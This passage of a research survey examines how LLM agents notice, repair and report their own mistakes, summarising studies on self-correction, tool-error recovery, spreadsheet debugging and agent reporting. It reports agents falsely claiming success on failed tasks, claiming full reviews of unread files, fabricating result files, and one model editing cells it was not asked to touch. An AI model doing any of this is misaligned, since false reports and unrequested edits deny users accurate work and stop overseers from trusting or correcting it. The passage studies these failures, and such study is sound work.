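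Bookkeeping contains both kinds of work. An agent can add up a column again to check the total. It can't check the Northgate posting as easily by rereading its reasons, because they are all true. The amount was €4,800, and Northgate Services had an open invoice for that amount. The agent would have to notice that it never compared the full supplier name.

### The blind spot and the word "Wait"

A model can also leave an error in its own text even when it has the knowledge to reject it. Tsui's test, described earlier, distinguishes this from a lack of knowledge by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. On the easiest questions, such as 1 + 1 with the planted answer 3, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own answer.

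The table gives average success for the open models without special reasoning training. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the model's own wrong answer and let the model continue.

| Planted error | In the user's message | In the model's own answer | In its own answer, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Error added to a GSM8K solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
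| Genuine error from a harder maths solution | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could correct these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Because every case contained an error, the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would make a model give up a correct answer, which is the harm Huang and colleagues found.

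The size of the blind spot varies between tests. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into open models' reasoning and found that the models often corrected them as they continued, sometimes openly and sometimes without comment. Models with no training in long reasoning did this too. Tsui treats the 64.5% average as a product of his controlled design, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how often agents miss their mistakes at work.

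### Moving the same claim to another role

The program that runs an agent labels each piece of text in the prompt by its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this label determines if an agent objects to a false claim.

Chen and colleagues took an agent's correct reasoning on a problem and inserted a wrong claim as a new thought, such as 5 × 16 = 96. The agent then continued for two turns. If it corrected the claim unprompted, they dropped the problem, so the test contains only errors that the agent had failed to correct on its own.

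Next, they told the agent to audit its reasoning and to name and correct any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the agent's own thought. In the other conditions, the agent also received an exact copy as a user message (with or without "Wait"), as calculator output, or in a block labelled "memory" in the system instructions. A second model judged whether the agent explicitly said that the claim was wrong.

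Each percentage below comes from 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The user-message column is the version without "Wait".

| Model and task | Own thought only | User message | Tool result | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
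| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and task. Ten showed a statistically significant gain, with the best role adding between 23 and 93 points. Nine remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The memory block was usually the best role in maths, while the user message was best in logic.

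Some reasoning models had little room to improve. At baseline, gpt-oss-20B named the error in 77% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 did so in every case, though with only 10 to 13 trials per condition. Reasoning training does not guarantee a high baseline, since Qwen3-30B started at 53%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4, and gained 30 points from the memory block.

### How much the label explains

The copy repeats the claim at the end of the prompt, and repetition alone might draw the agent's attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems by repeating the claim inside the agent's own thought. The rate rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a gain that could easily be chance, whereas it reached 70.0% with the memory block. Repetition therefore explains little of the effect.

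Separating the claim from the surrounding text explains more of the benefit. Plain brackets around the copy raised the rate to 33.3%, and a neutral tag with no role raised it to 40.0%, close to the 43% for a user message. For this model, most of the benefit of the user role may therefore come from presenting the claim as a separate item.

The wording of the tag also matters. When a nonsense word replaced "memory" but the text stayed among the system's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in only 30.0% of cases. With "retrieved", it did so in 63.3%, almost as often as with "memory". Chen and colleagues didn't test the word "memory" outside the system's instructions, so they can't fully separate the effect of the role from that of the word. Their evidence supports the broader claim that a model objects more readily to a statement that looks like a separate item from an outside source.

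General warnings worked less well. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%, and warning it about its arithmetic lowered the rate to zero. The agent usually recalculated the answer without naming the wrong step.

Because the models recalculated silently, openly flagging the error made little difference to whether the final answer was correct. At baseline, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly in 76.7% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 70.0%, although they rarely or never named the error. With the memory block, Qwen2.5-72B rose to 80.0% and Llama-3.3-70B fell to 56.7%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with 30 problems the test could miss a real change of ten percentage points. When the claim appeared as a tool result, Llama-3.3-70B named the error in 3% of cases and answered correctly in 87%.

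Flagging an error is still useful in delegated work, where other people or systems may already have relied on the wrong figure. But an agent can't use relabelling to find the error, because someone must first know which claim to copy. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how often an agent would reject a correct claim relabelled in the same way, which matters when most postings are right.

A simple instruction can also override a model's tendency to doubt outside claims. On problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from the memory block in 3.3% of cases. When it was told to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. An agent that works from stored notes may well have such an instruction.

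### Three explanations

One explanation for the blind spot is that training data contains few corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the example answers that developers use to train models. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which cut its blind spot by 76%. On the altered GSM8K problems, its success rate at correcting errors in its own answers rose from 2% to 36%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

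The second explanation is the role label, and Chen and colleagues' evidence for it has support from other studies. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs described as another model's. People are similarly lenient towards their own arguments. Tsui found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal state differed when an error was its own and when it was the user's. When he shifted the state towards the user's side while the model read its own error, its success on the altered GSM8K problems rose from 2% to 26%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

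These two explanations are compatible, because training may teach a model to question what others tell it but give it few examples of questioning itself. But the label can't be the whole mechanism, because "Wait" improved correction while barely moving the internal state in the direction Tsui had found.

The third explanation is that a second look relies on the same knowledge and assumptions as the first. If a model misreads a medical scan, it will probably misread it again when it checks the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own. The comparison adjusts for differences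 in how lenient the models are in general and how hard the errors are to spot.

This also fits Tsui's earlier result that models missed most of their natural errors even when he presented them as someone else's, since attributing an error to someone else doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks.

The most important explanation therefore depends on the error. A planted claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 contradicts arithmetic the model can do correctly, so training and labels have a large effect on whether it flags the claim. A model's own errors often agree with its assumptions. The Northgate posting is an example, and checking the invoice would probably help the model find the error more than a new label would.

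### Training models to correct themselves

Adding examples of successful correction to the training data isn't enough to teach a model to correct itself, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, on its first attempt and only 41.4% after a second. Training on its own successful corrections made this drop slightly larger. After training on wrong answers paired with right ones, its second attempt scored just 1.8 points higher than its first.

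There were two reasons. The examples contained the old model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. The model also tended to learn that it was safest to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct work alone, it stopped changing its answers altogether.

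Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for good results. Because the attempts come from the model as it currently is, it practises on the mistakes it makes now. Training has two stages:

1. The model earns reward for a correct second attempt, while a constraint keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed by perfecting the first answer and copying it.
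2. The model earns reward for both attempts, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

After training with SCoRe, a model's second attempt on MATH raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2. The method needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, so it is easier to apply to maths and code than to business decisions that have no agreed answer.

Reasoning models learn a similar habit because their training rewards correct results, which they reach more often when they catch their own errors. Tsui found little or no blind spot in such models. Adding "Wait" brought ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. For example, it raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on its own errors from 11.7% to 86.8%, compared with 84.3% when the model reasoned first.

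Models seem better at correcting errors when they check a recent step than when they review a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and reviewed a finished answer 6.1 times. When they corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one. When they reviewed a finished answer, they mostly restated it, whether or not it was correct. An agent is thus more likely to catch the Northgate error while it is still deciding where to post the payment than in a final review of all forty payments.

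Training models directly to check their work also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge whether their own solutions were right. They became much more accurate at this, and better at noticing and correcting errors while they reasoned.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line tasks described earlier. After reaching a complete solution, the agents tried to verify it in 99.5% of cases. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, but the agents could run commands, so the gain may not have come from rereading. Many wrong solutions still passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

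## From flagging a mistake to fixing it

An agent that recognises a mistake may still fail to repair it, and some mistakes disappear although the agent never recognises them. Let $d$ be the share of errors that the agent recognises, $q$ the share of recognised errors that it then repairs, and $u$ the share of all errors that disappear without visible recognition. The share of errors that end up repaired is then

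$$R = dq + u.$$

The earlier fifty-step calculation used 60% for $d$ and 80% for $q$, and left out $u$.

Suppose that at step 19 the Northgate agent writes that it may have posted an earlier payment to the wrong supplier. It has recognised the error, which raises $d$. If it then reverses the posting from step 12, credits Northgate Supplies and matches the new payment to the right invoice, it has repaired the error, which raises $q$. If it books an advance payment anyway, $d$ still rises but $q$ falls.

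Errors that count towards $u$ are harder to see in a trace, because their repair looks like ordinary work. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has found that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages. Eventually it ends the loop by selecting the suitable product, without ever mentioning the loop.

More checks help an agent when $d$ is low, but when $q$ is low they mostly produce more warnings that the agent doesn't act on properly.

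### How often agents recover

Duan and colleagues' collection of traces, ReInBench, records both whether agents recognise their errors and whether they recover from them. It contains 986 runs on desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets, and 273 runs on websites. Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Each error had its own criterion for recovery, a visible state showing that the problem was gone, so an agent got no credit for merely saying it had fixed the error.

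Agents recognised and repaired 553 of the 1,403 errors, so $dq$ is 39.4%. Another 172 disappeared without visible recognition, so $u$ is 12.3%. Adding the two gives an $R$ of 51.7%.

ReInBench does not show how many of the other 678 errors the agents recognised but failed to repair, so it gives only limits for $d$ and $q$. If agents recognised none of those errors, they noticed 39.4% of their mistakes ($d$) and fixed 100% of the ones they noticed ($q$). If they recognised all of them, $d$ was 87.7% and $q$ was 44.9%. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, no response to a flagged problem fully removed the error, which suggests that repair is at least part of the difficulty.

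The gap in recovery between desktop tasks (54.8%) and web tasks (32.8%) cannot be attributed to the type of work alone, because the web agent used a different model, GPT-5, in a different program. Its traces also had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error was gone.

On the desktop tasks, three models worked under similar conditions.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Share recovered | Errors left per 100 runs |
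|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and so left slightly fewer uncorrected. On tasks where all three models made errors, their recovery rates still differed, at 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%, so the gap is not only due to the models making errors on different tasks. The models also often recovered fully on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one model did so on 52.9%, and all three did so on 7.8%.

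When agents repaired an error, they had usually recognised it about one step after making it. Repair times varied more. In desktop tasks, 73.3% of repairs came within two steps of recognition, but some took dozens of steps. These figures leave out errors that agents failed to repair, so they don't show that agents usually notice a mistake within a step. In the failed coding runs of Zhao and colleagues, the first visible symptom typically came much later than that.

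Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier repair, although in these cases it had not prevented another error of the same type. Another explanation is that some types of error are easier to fix, so an agent that recovers from one is more likely to recover from another of the same type.

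### Repair and task completion

Agents that repaired only some of their errors completed tasks no more often than agents that repaired none. Among the 727 runs with errors, the completion rate was 18.0% with partial recovery, 20.6% with no recovery and 60.0% with full recovery.

These figures do not prove that repairing errors caused the higher completion rate, because an easy task or a strong model makes both repair and completion more likely. The groups also differ in how many errors they can contain. A run where the agent repaired only some errors must contain at least two, while a run with no repairs may contain a single minor error. To measure the effect of repair, researchers would have to copy a run at the moment of the error, fix the error in one copy and let both continue, but ReInBench contains only the original runs.

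Still, fixing one error may often not be enough. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test in which agents build, correct and chart business workbooks, tracked what happened after agents ran into errors such as a crashed script. In the financial modelling tasks where this happened, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error 47% of the time but produced a fully correct workbook only 9% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50% and 45%. When Opus fixed an error, the rest of its work was usually right, whereas MiniMax's usually contained other mistakes.

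Groups of agents show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared debates that reached a right answer with debates that reached a wrong one. The agents ran on open models, many of them small. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a group that never corrects a decisive mistake can hardly reach the right answer. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative, because it suggests that more careful reasoning at the start does not explain why some debates succeeded.

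### Predicting which errors will resolve

Agents recover from about half of their errors unaided, so a supervisor who steps in after every error will often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the mistake itself. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, which predicts whether an agent will recover from a given error. It uses the task and up to five steps of the trace, ending at the error, with the agent's reasoning and any screenshots.

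ReCoF predicts whether an agent will recover from an error. Several small classifiers, trained on earlier errors, look for patterns in the text and screenshots that preceded a recovery or a failure to recover. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, separately assesses the situation and makes its own prediction. A final model combines the predictions, weighting each classifier according to GLM's prediction and which model the agent runs on.

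Duan and colleagues tested ReCoF on 238 errors from desktop tasks that it had not seen in training. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The last column, derived from their published results, gives the score of a rule that always predicts recovery.

| Agent's model | ReCoF | GLM-5.3-Flash alone | Always predicting recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.8% | 70.0% | 55.8% |
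| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.1% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF's extra components added almost nothing to asking a language model. However, ReCoF found more of the errors that the agent would not have fixed. It caught 58.9% to 74.7% of them, depending on the agent's model, while GLM alone caught 44.4% to 56.6%. About three in ten of ReCoF's warnings were about errors that the agent would have fixed anyway.

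A business could not yet use ReCoF to decide when to step in. Its input includes the position of the error, so something else would have to detect the error first. Duan and colleagues also did not test whether intervening on the basis of its predictions improves results. The right decision depends on the harm waiting could do as well as the chance of recovery. A business can leave a wrong entry in a draft for a few steps, but it needs to stop a wrong payment before the money leaves the bank, even if the agent would probably notice the error soon.

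### Four kinds of tool error

When a tool call fails, the agent often receives an error message, so choosing a response is harder than recognising the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) divides such errors into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A server is temporarily unavailable | Repeat the same call, if that is safe |
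| Fixable | An edit fails because a required field is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | A service refuses access without a token that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context: try another path or command, or report the problem |

Repeating a call is safe if it only reads data, or if the receiving system rejects duplicates. Otherwise the agent must find out what happened to the original call before retrying. If the connection times out after an agent submits a €4,800 supplier payment, the bank may already have made the payment. An agent that treats the timeout as a transient error and retries could pay the supplier twice.

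Smaller open models often respond wrongly to a failed call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The same five corrected a fixable call in 2% to 80% of cases.

### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues then tested whether these choices depend on where the error message appears in the conversation. Normally the message arrives as the result of the failed call. In another version, the program deleted the failed call and its result, and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's request. They ran each version with and without a sentence of advice, for example that the failure was temporary and the same call should work next time. The experiment used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data.

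For transient and fixable errors, moving the message from the ordinary tool result to a note improved the next action in five of the six models, even without advice. Adding advice to the tool result also helped in five. When both versions carried the same advice, the note worked better in four models and significantly worse in none. Chen and colleagues had found that a model's willingness to call a claim wrong depends on where the claim appears in the conversation. Here, the message's position also affected what the agent did next.

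Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling the tool after an unrecoverable error instead of telling the user. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even when explicitly ordered not to call any tool again. When the program put the note in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

A larger experiment therefore kept the failed call in the conversation and added the note as a new user message. It brought the total number of models tested to 13, all open and with up to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the original conversation, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed it. For the other models, replacing the call and adding the note after it worked about equally well on average. A business that removes failed calls from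 an agent's history could make the agent continue after errors that would previously have made it stop.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into histories from real sessions with a coding agent. When the failed call was kept and followed by the note, two Qwen3.6 models chose the right action in 55.6% and 57.8% of cases, 34 percentage points more than with the ordinary message. Because the note includes advice on what to do, these results measure how well the models follow advice and provide little evidence of whether they could have worked out the right response themselves.

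In real use, a program has to infer the kind of error before it can give advice. Woo and colleagues added this step to the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools. Success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A comparison program that was given the exact kind of every fault scored 17 to 19 points higher still, so tools that report clearly what went wrong would probably help agents more than cleverer wording.

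The same software made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a test that scores the final state after a longer task. A better response at one step may not be enough for a task to succeed when it depends on many other steps.

The effect on unrecoverable errors was clearest in a small trial with a coding agent running on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the notes switched on, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, it did so in seven and wrote a file of made-up results in the other five. The experiments did not include the leading commercial models, which may already handle such messages well.

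### Incomplete repairs in spreadsheets

The Northgate posting produced no error message at step 12, and many errors in business documents don't produce one either. The debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* test whether agents can find and repair such errors. Finance professionals planted ten types of error in 100 workbooks, including double-counted values, mixed units and costs with the wrong sign. The workbooks had 21 sheets on average, and the instructions didn't say where the errors were. The agents hadn't made the errors themselves, so the tasks test their ability to repair a document without the added difficulty of doubting their own work.

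Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models, but it fully corrected only 12% of the workbooks. GPT-5.2 corrected 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%. On average, Opus correctly changed 50.4% of the cells that needed changing. Its score for whole workbooks was lower partly because a single wrong cell anywhere in a workbook meant failure, and because the comparison could reject a valid alternative solution.

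In one task, Opus had to remove double counting from a 13-sheet model of the company Monro. After 17 steps of inspection, it had found all three errors. In one, the balance sheet took both capital leases and the part due within a year from the same cells, so it counted the same debt twice. Opus fixed the other two but left this one, because it had grouped the error with averages that might have been intentional. One cell that depended on it then showed 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14. *SpreadsheetBench 2* classes this as insufficient inspection, but the trace shows that Opus had already located the problem. It needed only to check the two references closely enough to see that they could not both be right.

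Opus also damaged correct work while trying to repair something else. In a model of the software company Atlassian, it had to correct font colours that showed whether a cell contained an input or a formula. It recognised the colour scheme, but then began a general audit and changed formulas it hadn't been asked to change. In cell C90, which only needed a blue font, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3. None of the cells that needed correction ended up right.

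Across all types of task, the most common causes of Opus's failures were insufficient inspection and choosing the wrong target. Choosing the wrong target means taking the right step in the wrong place or with the wrong cells. For example, when Opus had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity while completing a model of Procter & Gamble, it copied the numerator of a neighbouring formula. That numerator included short-term debt, but the ratio needed only long-term debt. The formula ran without an error and looked like the one beside it, but the result in one cell was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265.

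Repairing a spreadsheet can also spread damage to linked cells. In a banking model, Opus filled empty cells with formulas that were correct by the textbook but pointed to the wrong rows. Other formulas relied on some of those cells being empty, so they broke too. Only three of the 73 cells came out right. An agent correcting a ledger faces the same risk, so before changing an entry it needs to check what depends on it, as well as whether the new entry is right.

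Newer models may do better, but there are no debugging scores to show it. As of June 2026, *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) listed results only for the same eight models, all from March. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI builds financial models in Excel. That is a strong result, but building a workbook doesn't require finding errors hidden in one.

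### Judging and acting

Opus chose to leave a known error in the Monro model, which raises the question of whether judging work and acting on that judgement are separate abilities. In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two separately in 35 models. They used 130 problems in medical diagnosis, system troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistics. Most had no single right answer, because the aim was to see how models revise their views.

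Each problem had three steps:

1. The model analysed the problem alone and stated its confidence in five claims.
2. It reviewed its analysis with the help of three questions: which claim it was least sure of, what the best argument against its most confident claim was, and whether its analysis contradicted itself.
3. It revised the original analysis again after reading the views of eight other AI models and a summary of the majority position.

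Language models then graded the answers on "evaluation", which is how well a model assessed the quality of reasoning, and "control", which is how well it adjusted its approach and resisted unjustified pressure. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that evaluation improves as models get larger but control does not. Their own scores for OpenAI's models do not support this.

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
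|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

Evaluation and control scores both rise by about 20 points from the weakest model to the strongest. In Google's Gemma family, control rose more than evaluation between the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions, and both then fell in the next generation.

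Evaluation was also the weakest ability in all 35 models, relative to each model's other scores. Abtahi and colleagues read this as a gap between knowing and doing. But a low evaluation score would mean that models are worse at judging than at acting, the opposite of what happened in the Monro case. The graders may also simply have marked evaluation more harshly. A single common factor accounted for 80% of the differences between models, so the grades barely distinguish the two abilities.

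In the experiment, five models revised an average of 37% of their claims when asked in general terms to review their analysis, and 96% when asked the three specific questions. A business that wants an agent to reconsider its work should probably ask about particular weak points, though an agent that revises nearly everything may also introduce errors into claims that were correct.

Some models also revised for poor reasons. In another test on 11 models, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures for how strongly the other models agreed but left those models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.2 points, while Mistral Small 3.1's moved by 11.6. An agent that responds like Mistral Small 3.1 could drop a correct doubt about a posting because several other agents had approved it.

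*MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models on agent tasks and found that they often failed to use what they knew about their own weaknesses when they had to act. By its estimate, about 56% of agent tasks fail silently unless something outside the model restricts what it can do.

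## What agents report when work is wrong or incomplete

A business usually reads an agent's closing report rather than its trace. In the Northgate example, the agent reports that all forty payments are matched, although €4,800 is in the wrong supplier's account. False reports like this have several possible causes, which need different remedies.

The agent may not know that it has failed. If the payment to Northgate Services had never come up, nothing in the trace would have contradicted the wrong posting, and an honest agent would have written the same report. The agent may also have the evidence and not use it, as happened at step 19, when the accounting system found no open invoice. Or it may report work that it never did, as it would if it claimed to have compared every supplier's full name with the invoice when the trace showed that it never opened an invoice. Training an agent to be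 candid helps only when it has something to disclose, so an agent that doesn't know it failed needs a better check of its work.

Researchers can separate these cases only by comparing the agent's report with the trace, which shows whether the agent did the work it reported. The final state of a database can show that the report is false, but not why.

### Failed tasks reported as completed

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the database showed afterwards. Advani uses "false success" to mean a failed task that the agent reports as completed.

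The 9,876 runs came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom requests. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all older than the leading models of late 2026. They failed 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 36% of these failures, admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 44%, and ended with an unclear message in 20%. The 616 false claims of success amount to about 6% of all runs. If the agents also claimed success in every run that succeeded, about 7% of their success claims would be false.

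False success made up between 45% and 48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer could also check the state of the service, so a false claim was easier to expose. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain and it contained just 15 false successes. The method of labelling may also contribute. Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for certain phrases, and a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure, so a domain where agents often hand over will look more honest. (On a sample of 200 messages, human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.)

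GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly 30% to 35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen's reasoning before a false claim was long, but it consisted mostly of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. That looks like a failure to seek or use evidence. For most runs, though, a comparison with the database can't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or never issued a refund.

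Advani found a higher rate of false success, 75.8%, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments. These agents ran on much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents do this. It also covers only the 1,879 failures in which the agent recorded an explicit verdict, and leaves out 3,120 runs that ended without one. The result is still useful because the agents wrote "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody had to interpret a closing message. In the typical false success, the agent looked things up repeatedly, changed nothing and then recorded a success.

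### Reviews that leave files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with traces instead. They count an agent as overclaiming if it reports work that its own trace shows it did not do, whether or not the result is any good. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files:

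- turn a software team's backlog into a plan
- vet a collection of mathematical proofs
- audit the security of a billing service
- review the configuration of a computing infrastructure
- decide whether a payments service is ready for release

No task depended on broken tools or missing files, and all the files fit within each model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. The commercial models ran in their makers' own agent software.

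Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, they misled the user by claiming a full review or not disclosing the unread files. The table gives results for the eight commercial models. The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Didn't disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
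| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

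(Gemini refused the three code-related reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.)

Failing to mention a gap is less serious than making a false statement, and most of Grok-4.6's high total comes from such omissions. The 52.8% figure is the relevant one for readers who count only explicit claims. But the user had asked in the prompt how the agent scoped its review, so a report that doesn't mention the unread files leaves that question unanswered.

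Smyth and colleagues use a lenient definition of reading. They count a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line found only in that file, so a search that returns one such line is enough. They chose this definition because an agent may sensibly search a file without reading all of it. An agent that saw one such line from each file and claimed to have read everything in full therefore does not count as overclaiming. Agents touched every file in 32.1% of runs but read every line in only 19.3%, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. A stricter definition would find more incomplete reviews and probably more false claims.

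Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, compared with 1.8% when they had not. The false claim therefore doesn't itself cause the misses, but it removes the user's reason to look again.

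Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so losing track of one or two files near the end of a long job doesn't explain the overclaiming well. The test can't show whether an agent knew it hadn't read everything, because an agent that never checked which files it had opened would produce the same report and trace as one that deliberately overstated its work.

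When agents delegated parts of a job, their work improved more than their reports about it. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the task. Agents were more likely to touch every file when subagents were required. But 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete misled the user, depending on the model. The main agent often relies on its subagents' reports, and Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

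These rates do not apply to delegated work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested collections of files in the tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage.

### Progress reports before the end

Many programs that run agents also use the model's reports to decide whether to continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to restore a customer's mobile data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was only 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the program stopped.

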